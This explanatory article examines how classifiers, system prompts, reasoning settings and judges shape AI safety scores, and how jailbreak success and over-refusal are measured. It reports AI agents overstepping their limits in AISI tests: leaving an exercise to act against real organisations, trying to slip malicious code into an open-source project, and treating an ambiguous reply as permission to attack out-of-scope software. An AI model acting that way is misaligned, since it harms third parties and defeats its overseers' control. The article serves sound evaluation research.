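# How safeguards, system prompts and reasoning settings affect safety comparisons between AI models

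## What is being tested when an AI model's safety is measured?

A large language model generates text, and increasingly operates software, using billions of numbers (its weights) that a developer sets by training. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test these models for safety. They ask a model for help with something harmful, or stage a situation in which it could do damage, and count how often it gives the help or does the damage. The results are usually percentages, and people compare them to conclude that one company's model is safer than another's.

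Strictly speaking, a model is only its weights, and few people use one on its own. Anyone who opens ChatGPT or Claude uses a deployed system, which consists of the model plus the instructions, filters, routing and monitoring the developer has added.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells the same model under two names with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on pre-release testing published at launch. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions in November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The answer to "how safe is this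 model?" therefore depends on which of the two is tested, even though the weights are the same and the tester has changed no settings.

### One request, layer by layer

A thief and a security professional checking an employer's machines could use the same words to ask for working code that exploits a known flaw in a piece of server software.

The developer's account checks come first. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access to Mythos, and a security firm that passes may get the exploit it requests. OpenAI loosens refusals for some users and tightens them for others. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained that earlier model to refuse more often for users it had flagged as potentially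 high risk. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. These cases slightly blur the line between model and system, because the model's weights produce the refusals but information about the account determines how strict they are.

The input classifier comes next. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not, and can block them. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems and runs them on every user request to Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which check the model's internal numerical states for signs of abuse as it works, not just the text going in or out.

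If the classifier flags the exploit request, the system can refuse it or fall back, which means sending it to a different model. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who records such an answer as Fable's is including another model's output in Fable's score.

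Anthropic intends users to see this switch. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, at the launch of Fable 5, the company meant to subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. Anthropic later replaced that safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model and revised the system card to match. Under the original plan, an outside tester might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do.

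A request that gets past the classifier reaches the model along with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator (a company that builds its own product on a developer's model) places before the conversation. The user usually does not see it. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the system prompt includes safety instructions. An operator might instead write "you assist our security team", which would make our exploit request look like routine work. OpenAI can also add what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

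Many current models then write out a long chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI says it trains its models to apply its safety policies during this step. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text the model may generate. After reasoning, the model answers, or refuses if its training leads it to. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so nobody can switch them off like a filter. To test without them, Anthropic uses a separate "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards.

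An output classifier can still stop or replace the answer. Monitoring continues after the user has the answer, and OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption among its layers. This cannot take back an exploit, but it can lead to a suspended account, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs many more answers. A test that ends when the answer appears does not measure this protection.

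Control over these layers is uneven, and so is the view from outside.

| Layer | Who sets it | What an outside tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | The account's verified status; not necessarily a risk flag |
| Input classifier | Developer, who may relax it for an approved evaluator | A block, but seldom the rule behind it |
| Routing and fallback | Developer | The switch, if the developer discloses it |
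| System prompt | Developer in its own app; operator or evaluator through the API | All of it if the tester wrote it; otherwise often nothing |
| Reasoning effort | Developer sets the default; operator, user or evaluator can often change it | The setting, where the product shows it; often not the full reasoning |
| Model | Developer, through training | The answers; the weights only if the developer releases them |
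| Output classifier | Developer; operators can add their own | A stopped or replaced answer |
| Later monitoring | Developer, and the operator for its own product | Nothing, short of a warning or a suspension |

The layers are also hard for an outside tester to distinguish. A tester who receives only "I can't help with that" may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model's weights, a classifier or the status of the account.

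The layers a request passes through depend on the surface, which is the route by which someone reaches the model. The surface may be a consumer app, the developer's API (the interface through which programs call the model), a coding tool, or another company's hosting service. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that ChatGPT can include instructions and safety filters that OpenAI's API lacks. Evaluators may also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, leads it through steps or runs several copies together. They also choose the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects each next word.

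A test's configuration consists of its safeguards, system prompt, reasoning effort, surface, scaffold and sampling. Configurations range from a bare-model test, with external safeguards off and no product system prompt, to a shipped-system test, which uses the deployed system as users get it, with safeguards on and settings at their defaults. Many tests fall somewhere between, and the labels are imprecise. In the same system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" and, a few pages later, as having "no safeguards". A reader comparing Mythos with another company's unfiltered model would need to know which of these two conditions applied.

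### Misuse, and misbehaviour without a misuser

People use "safety" to mean two different things in these tests. One is whether the system resists misuse by a person who wants to do harm, as with the exploit request. The other is whether the model tends to act badly when nobody has asked it to. For example, an assistant that edits code might get around a broken permission check because that is the quickest way to finish the job, or tell its user that a task is complete when it isn't. Bowman and colleagues tested for both, scoring cooperation with human misuse separately from behaviour such as flattering a user's delusions or leaking a company's documents to the press.

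External safeguards, the protections that sit outside the model, mostly address misuse. A classifier can usually detect a misuse attempt because the request or the answer has a dangerous subject, such as a pathogen, an exploit or a bomb. Bad conduct on the model's own initiative tends to happen in the middle of legitimate work. If a user asks for a software fix and the model takes a harmful action twenty steps later, a filter trained to spot requests for weapons has nothing to detect, because the topic is harmless.

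The division isn't perfect. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring, which looks for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour by the model itself, whenever customers use Astra with tools. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes the safeguards on the later GPT-6.2 models as covering both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the models. But it also calls alignment, or training the model to behave as intended, its "primary lever" here and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Prompt injection falls between the two categories because there is a wrongdoer, but it isn't the person making the request. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them while working for somebody else then acts against its own user.

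Switching off the classifiers could greatly change a misuse score but leave a score for the model's own conduct about the same. System prompts and reasoning effort act on the model itself, so they can change either score.

### How testers count

The most common measure of misuse resistance is attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful answer or action. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If 30 of 1,000 attempts work, the rate is 3%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* tries and counts the model as successful only if all of them fail. If each try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% attack success rate on single tries would therefore have a rate of about 63% if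 each attempt consisted of 100 tries.

Refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests but bad on harmless ones, where it reflects over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that the system should have answered. An attack success rate means little without an over-refusal rate, because a system that refused every request would stop every attack but be useless. Refusals and successful attacks do not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither. For example, a model can explain in general terms why a type of software flaw is dangerous without providing the exploit. OpenAI's main measure in its content tests, the safe completion rate, accounts for this by counting the responses that comply with OpenAI's policies, whether or not the model refused. Other developers' policies may prohibit different content.

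A judge decides which answers were harmful. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions, but sometimes it is a fixed rule, such as a search for refusal phrases. Bowman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 as a judge and didn't tell it the name of the tested model, though the answers occasionally revealed which model had written them.

Even with everything else standardised, a safety comparison can mislead when the judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless has different error rates for different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises this problem. As an invented example, suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from either. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of the first model's harmless answers as harmful, that model's measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 10.8%. If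 it wrongly marks 10% of the second model's harmless answers, perhaps because that model often discusses a danger at length before declining, the second model's measured rate is 18%.

### Confounds, interactions and the missing label

If a magazine tests one car's brakes on a dry road and another's in the rain, and the first car stops sooner, it may have better brakes, or the weather may explain the result. The weather is a confound, which is a difference in test conditions that could explain a difference in scores that people attribute to the things under test. The magazine can fix this by testing both cars in the same conditions. But if the cars have different tyres, the first might stop sooner in the dry and the second in the wet. This is an interaction: a condition affects one car more than the other, here by enough to reverse the ranking. Testing both cars in the same conditions doesn't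 remove the interaction, so the ranking still depends on whether the magazine tests them in the dry or the wet.

Safety tests of AI models are open to both problems. A company that tests its own product with classifiers on and a rival's model through an API without them has a confound. If both models get the same cautious system prompt, and one follows such prompts closely while the other largely ignores them, there is an interaction, and identical settings will not remove it. (What a fair test should look like, given this, is a question for later.)

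In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. They note that work on frontier AI typically looks at factors beyond any specific application. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that safety is a property of models, and compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

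The reply seems closer to the truth, at least for measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case on misuse, because the exploit request reads the same whether it comes from a professional or a thief, and only something outside the model can tell them apart. But a tendency to cheat on a task or deceive a user is in the weights and stays there wherever the model is deployed, even if a prompt can elicit or suppress it.

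On either view, it is a mistake to report a safety score as a property of the model alone, as most reports do, because the score also depends on the model's configuration, the attack and the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise argues that attack success rates should be read together with the judging method, the attack's settings and the target's configuration. Developers sometimes report part of this information. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled", according to Help Net Security, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the two models in one comparison as "both at max", meaning maximum reasoning effort. Those are capability results, however, and each description covers only one setting. If a headline gives a safety score without even that much detail, readers can't tell whether a gap between two companies comes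 from their models, their filters or a user-selected setting.

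## How much do classifiers and other external safeguards change the result?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports an Anthropic test in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its trained refusals. When the researchers added external classifiers, fewer than 5% succeeded. They did not change the model's weights, so the classifiers account for the whole difference. If the two results appeared under different companies' names, readers would probably conclude that one company had trained a much safer model.

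### How the filters work

An output classifier that scores only complete answers makes the user wait, so Sharma and colleagues built a streaming classifier. After each token (a word or part of one), it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

The system can't take back text that is already on the user's screen. When Anthropic ran a contest that paid outsiders to break the system, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One entry looked like a complete break until Anthropic traced it to the bug. The classifier had worked, but participants still received the text, so a test of the deployed system should count that against it.

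The developer chooses the classifier's threshold for blocking answers. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so a developer can improve its score on an attack benchmark just by lowering it.

The developer also chooses which subjects a classifier covers. Anthropic's researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, have a model generate examples of each, and train the classifier on those examples. The classifiers behind the 5% figure cover only chemical weapons, so they would do little to change a score on fraud or hate speech.

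In a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the separate input and output classifiers, partly because some harmful answers look harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. This takes more compute, so the final version runs a probe first. The probe is a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full-sized classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

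### How much harm gets through

For a system that blocks whatever its classifier flags, the harm that reaches users is a product of two rates:

harmful answers delivered = (rate at which the model complies) × (rate at which the classifier misses those cases)

Suppose company A's model complies with 20% of a set of harmful requests, and its classifier misses 5% of those. Then 1% of the requests (20% × 5%) get a harmful answer. Company B's model complies with only 8%, but B has no classifier, so 8% of the requests get a harmful answer. B does better when the models are tested alone (8% against 20%), but A does better when the shipped systems are tested (1% against 8%). Both results are correct, so a headline that calls A or B safer is ambiguous unless it names the configuration tested.

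The miss rate in the formula has to be measured on "those cases", meaning the requests that the model would actually answer, and not on a general test set. Suppose A tests its classifier on 1,000 harmful requests and it misses 50, which is also 5%. A's model would refuse 800 of the 1,000 by itself, so missing those does no harm. If the 50 misses are spread evenly, 10 of them fall among the 200 requests that the model would answer, and 1% of all requests get through, as before. If all 50 fall among those 200, 5% of all requests get through. Such clustering is quite plausible, because a request worded strangely enough to get past the model's training may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training.

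A keeps its lead over B as long as its classifier misses fewer than 40% of those cases (8% divided by 20%). Some commercial filters miss more than that. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), Hu, Park and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire collected answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to 1,250 hand-written prompts, with no system prompt or external filter. Human reviewers judged 46 of the answers harmful, or 3.68%. The researchers then ran Microsoft's moderation service over the answers. It missed 30 of the 46, or 65%, so 2.40% of the prompts still ended in a harmful answer. With a filter like that, A's rate would be 13% (65% of 20%), and A would do worse than B on both tests.

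Microsoft's service is a general filter for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, and the study used its medium setting, so the 65% can't be applied to a specialised weapons classifier. But the result does show that readers learn little from being told only that a product "has a classifier".

### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped, and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of each layer of protection, using a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers had written in the contest. A helpful-only model, with no safety training, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The rate fell to about 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Together, the two classifiers missed about one in 28 of the cases where the trained model complied.

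Safety training appears to make almost no difference in that sequence, mostly because of the prompts used. People had written them to beat a system with classifiers, and many had disguised their questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training usually gave nothing harmful in return. For the test that produced the 86% figure, the researchers kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also used a different standard for a successful attack. So two closely related versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both without classifiers, have attack success rates of 14% and 86% in different parts of the paper.

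The paper's best evidence of robustness and its best evidence of usability come from different systems. For the contest, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none reported a jailbreak that answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the system they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, too many for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more tolerant version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations) and required 23.7% more computation. They tested this version only against automated attacks.

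Cunningham and colleagues partly closed that gap by having people attack four designs and measuring refusals for each. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
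| Older input and output pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing, but the claim that the last design is also the most robust rests on a single vulnerability. If that design were no better than the older pair, testers making 198,000 independent attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The comparison also has confounds like those in comparisons between companies, because the four designs protected three different Claude models, and the prize rules and target questions changed partway through. The researchers argue that the model matters little, because their earlier work found that the classifier mostly determines how robust the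 system is. They may well be right, but they didn't test all four designs on the same model. Expert testers outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues asked the same questions using two of the methods that had beaten the older classifiers, it got 32.3% right with one and 49% with the other. Yes-or-no scoring would count both methods as successful jailbreaks, though the second would give an attacker much better help.

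The refusal rates in the table are averages over all users, the great majority of whom never mention a chemical. Most people would hardly notice one refusal in 2,000 exchanges. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did. A toxicologist could therefore find the product close to unusable even if its published over-refusal rate were 0.05%. Researchers who report over-refusal in a comparison should state whose requests they used.

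### The same filter in a different place

Hu and colleagues ran Microsoft's filter on the requests only, on the answers only and on both, using the same 1,250 prompts each time. They also tried having a second model rewrite flagged answers.

| Filter | Ended in a harmful answer | Ended in a safe, relevant answer | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68% | 94.00% | 0% |
| Requests only | 1.28% | 47.84% | 49.76% |
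| Answers only | 2.40% | 85.68% | 9.60% |
| Requests and answers | 0.96% | 45.84% | 52.08% |
| Answers, with rewriting | 2.40% | 95.04% | 0.24% |

Moving one filter, without changing the model or the threshold, changed the rate of harmful answers by a factor of 2.5 and the rate of blocks by a factor of five. Two companies could use this product with the same model and get very different safety scores because they placed the filter differently.

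Filtering only the answers left users with far more useful responses. The researchers say this is because modern models already handle most harmful requests acceptably, so a filter on requests mostly blocks people who would have got a sensible refusal anyway. But the result depends on their definition of useful, which includes refusals that give a reason but counts any block as a failure. By the human labels, only 41 of the 622 requests that the input filter blocked were harmless. A company that doesn't mind blocking harmful requests without an explanation could reasonably choose to filter both requests and answers, given the same results.

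These differences are much smaller in ordinary traffic. When the researchers replayed 150,454 real requests from a product, filtering both requests and answers blocked 0.149% of them, and filtering only answers blocked 0.114%. The share of delivered answers that an automatic grader judged harmful barely changed. Gaps on a benchmark made up largely of harmful prompts are therefore a poor guide to what a typical customer will notice, though they still matter for the rare customer who is trying to do harm. The preference for filtering answers is also based on results from a chatbot. In an agent that can send emails or delete files, a filter that checks the final answer may run after the damage is done.

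### When a flag leads to a second model

If a flagged request goes to a fallback model, as it does with Anthropic's Fable, the system's total should include that model's harmful answers. The total is then the share of all requests that the classifier doesn't flag and the main model answers harmfully, plus the share of requests flagged times the rate at which the fallback model answers those harmfully.

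Company A's classifier might flag 60% of the harmful requests, including many that A's main model would have refused. If the fallback model complies with a tenth of the flagged requests, it adds 6 percentage points, so A answers 7% of the harmful requests instead of 1% and loses nearly all of its lead over B. The answers may be less dangerous if the fallback model has less knowledge, but a score that only counts compliance won't reflect that.

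The rewriting experiment had a more encouraging result. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote the 120 answers that the filter had flagged. The filter then passed 117 of the rewritten answers, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. The rate of harmful answers stayed at 2.40% because the 30 harmful answers the filter had missed were never sent to the rewriter. So handing a flagged case to a second model doesn't necessarily add harm. But Hu and colleagues had refined the second model's instructions so that it would produce a safe version, and they checked its output. An ordinary fallback model receives the user's request unchanged, and how much harm it adds depends on its training and any filters that cover it.

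In some cases close to self-harm, the rewritten answers left out information about where to get help. Neither of the main measures records this problem.

### A perfect score from the filter alone

In Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests based largely on government rules about AI, two models got a perfect score without answering any of the prompts. Naphade gave 14 models 2,680 prompts, two for each of 335 kinds of risk in each of four languages. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and the overall score is the average.

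GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.89 and Grok 4.3 at 0.72, with Mistral Large last at 0.17. But Naphade reports that API moderation blocked every prompt to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 before it reached the model, so their scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond. On this evidence, Opus 4.8 might be more cautious than Haiku 4.5 or much less cautious. Naphade acknowledges this and gives 0.17 to 0.89 as the range for models "judged on their own behavior", but the results table still ranks all 14 models together.

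Even as results for the shipped systems, the two perfect scores don't establish that the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 products are extremely safe. A filter that blocks every request would also score 1.00, and Naphade didn't test any harmless requests to see whether these filters block them too.

There is some reason to doubt the number. The prompts cover weapons and hacking, but also academic dishonesty, the treatment of workers and advice in heavily regulated industries. The advice prompts seem hard to recognise as harmful, since half of the other 12 models scored below 0.10 on them. The Anthropic classifiers described in published papers target a few kinds of weapon and flag about one exchange in 2,000. Filters of that sort seem unlikely to catch every request about cheating in an exam, in four languages.

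OpenAI and Anthropic may run broader filters than the published ones. Or a restriction on the test accounts may have blocked everything they sent. The paper does not explain how Naphade distinguished moderation blocks from other failures. Sending a few hundred harmless prompts from the same accounts would have done much to settle which explanation is right.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Evaluators who want to test the model itself often ask the developer to turn the filters off. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their filters when they tested each other's models in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, regularly tests advanced models' hacking abilities this way, by arrangement with the developers.

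AISI's main reason for testing with the filters off, given in its *Incident Report* (2026), is to measure the most that a model can do. This matters because filters fail. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that by December 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Testing with the filters off gives an idea of what an attacker could do with the model after getting past them. It also lets the tester see a whole run, including what an agent does after the point where a classifier would have stopped it.

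Such a test measures only the first factor in the formula and leaves out the miss rate, so it can't show how often the product would do the same thing or which of two products is safer to release. It also usually leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

In July 2026, AISI ran its best-known test of this kind, a hacking exercise meant to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It turned the classifiers off and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

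Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The share of runs is a fairer comparison than the number of actions, because Mythos had more runs and an agent can take many actions in a single run.

If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, but they weren't. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, which left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used. In its own report on the tests, OpenAI (2026) says that one of Sol's two actions involved an access token that another lab's agent had left in the open. Sol's only bad run might have gone differently if Sol had been tested alone.

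The task was also flawed because, in a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond what the exercise allowed. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of the faulty instructions, that alone would widen the gap, although AISI says that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. There is good evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes misbehave in these conditions, but the figures of 17 against 2 overstate the evidence that it does so more often than Sol.

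AISI and OpenAI both say that the configurations AISI tested are not on sale, so neither figure describes the products. OpenAI also says it will review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards and internet access, which may make such tests harder for outside testers to arrange.

In September AISI looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as a yes. AISI's main concern is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation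 and behaved differently as a result.

Classifiers usually do little about a model's own misconduct, but they could help here because an attack on somebody's software looks like hacking whether the user asked for it or the model came up with it. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the rate in the released product could be much lower than 29.2%. How much lower depends on how often the classifiers would miss the attacks in these runs, which can't be determined from what the safeguards are designed to do.

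OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security firm Socket, OpenAI said at launch that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The tasks were different, so both sets of results may be accurate. Astra could be better than Sol at respecting a clearly marked boundary but worse when an ambiguous reply seems to offer a way round it. A writer could therefore present either model as the one that "stays in scope" by citing only one set of results.

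AISI's most recent test, from December 2026, measured ability rather than misconduct. Models had to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. This time AISI gave the models no internet access.

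The results are so lopsided that it's hard to doubt the newer models are better at this task than Sol, but they don't show what the models would do for a paying customer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help. Measuring how much those safeguards help would require running the same exercise on the released product, with the classifiers on and an attacker trying to get past them.

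## How much does the system prompt change the result?

A system prompt changes what a model writes, whereas a classifier stops or replaces what the model has already written. The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how large the system prompt's effect is. Anthropic gave several of its models the same harmful and harmless requests, in seven languages, both on the API with no system prompt and with the system prompt from claude.ai. Classifiers and other production safeguards were off in both cases.

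| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests: no prompt | With claude.ai prompt | Refusals of harmless requests: no prompt | With claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

The differences are small in percentage points but large as a share of the failures. The system prompt reduced Sonnet 5's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 3.35% to 0.80%, or by about three quarters. It reduced Opus 4.8's rate by only about half, so Opus 4.8 is safer without the prompt and Sonnet 5 is safer with it. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error. This is an interaction of the kind described earlier, and it occurs even among models from a single company.

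The system prompt may not account for all of the improvement. Opus 5 always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while its API figure combines runs with reasoning on and off, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of reasoning.

The effect can be much bigger in longer conversations. Anthropic had a simulated user steer each model over several turns and counted the conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 rose from 69% without the system prompt to 90% with it, and Fable 5 rose from 58% to 96%. The scores are noisy, with margins of error of up to 14 points, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 58% and 54% without the prompt despite having the same weights. But Fable 5's 38-point rise is far too big to be noise.

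On election manipulation, however, Opus 5 scored 91% both times. That makes sense, because the prompt has a long section on self-harm and none on election interference.

### What a default prompt contains

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the system prompt in full. Much of the prompt is unrelated to safety, including a list of Anthropic's products, the model's knowledge cutoff date, and an instruction to avoid the word "honestly". Under its safety instructions, the model should help by default unless there is a concrete risk of serious harm. Detailed rules then cover child safety, weapons, malicious code and users in distress.

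Some of these rules would decide a test result by themselves. The prompt bars Claude from working on exploits even when the user gives a seemingly good reason, and tells it to explain that claude.ai doesn't allow this work even for legitimate purposes. So the security professional from the first section should get a refusal on claude.ai even if the model would otherwise have helped, while the same request through the API wouldn't be subject to that rule.

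The prompt also describes reminders, including a "cyber_warning", that Anthropic may insert into the conversation when a classifier is triggered. A classifier can therefore work by changing the model's instructions, without blocking anything. A test run with the classifiers off leaves out these reminders as well as any blocking.

API tests often have no system prompt because the API is meant for operators, who write their own. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the consumer prompt don't apply to the API. Unless the tester writes a system prompt, the model receives only the user's message.

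Many operators want an assistant that sticks to one job, and *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured how well system prompts achieve this. The researchers split a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. As the prompt grew, Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate rose from 2.50% to 23.52% on off-topic questions adapted to get past the restriction. Mistral 24B already refused 88.90% of plainly off-topic questions at the start, and lengthening the prompt made little difference. Most off-topic questions aren't dangerous, so these aren't safety scores in the usual sense, but they show that prompt length can affect one model much more than another.

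An operator can also loosen a model's behaviour. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compared prompts that put helpfulness above safety, gave them equal weight, or put safety first. Changing only the prompt substantially raised or lowered the refusal rate, and the prompts that stressed safety increased over-refusal.

### Better judgement or more caution?

A model that refuses more harmful requests under a new prompt may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It starts from the share of harmful requests refused, *H*, and the share of harmless requests refused, *F*. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

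discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. With a stern system prompt, it refuses 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones. A safety benchmark made up only of harmful requests would show an improvement of nine percentage points. But *d′* is still about 2, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its *c* has fallen to −0.5, which means it refuses more readily, and users get nearly twice as many refusals of harmless requests.

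*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied this method to 13 models on the same benchmark questions, using eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The models differed substantially in discriminability, the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The prompts mainly changed how readily a model refused, with smaller and less consistent effects on discriminability. Clearer prompts made models refuse more readily without reliably improving discriminability.

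If system prompts mostly move the criterion, comparing models by *d′* should depend less on the choice of prompt than comparing them by refusal rates. Measuring *d′* requires testing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and many safety benchmarks leave the harmless ones out.

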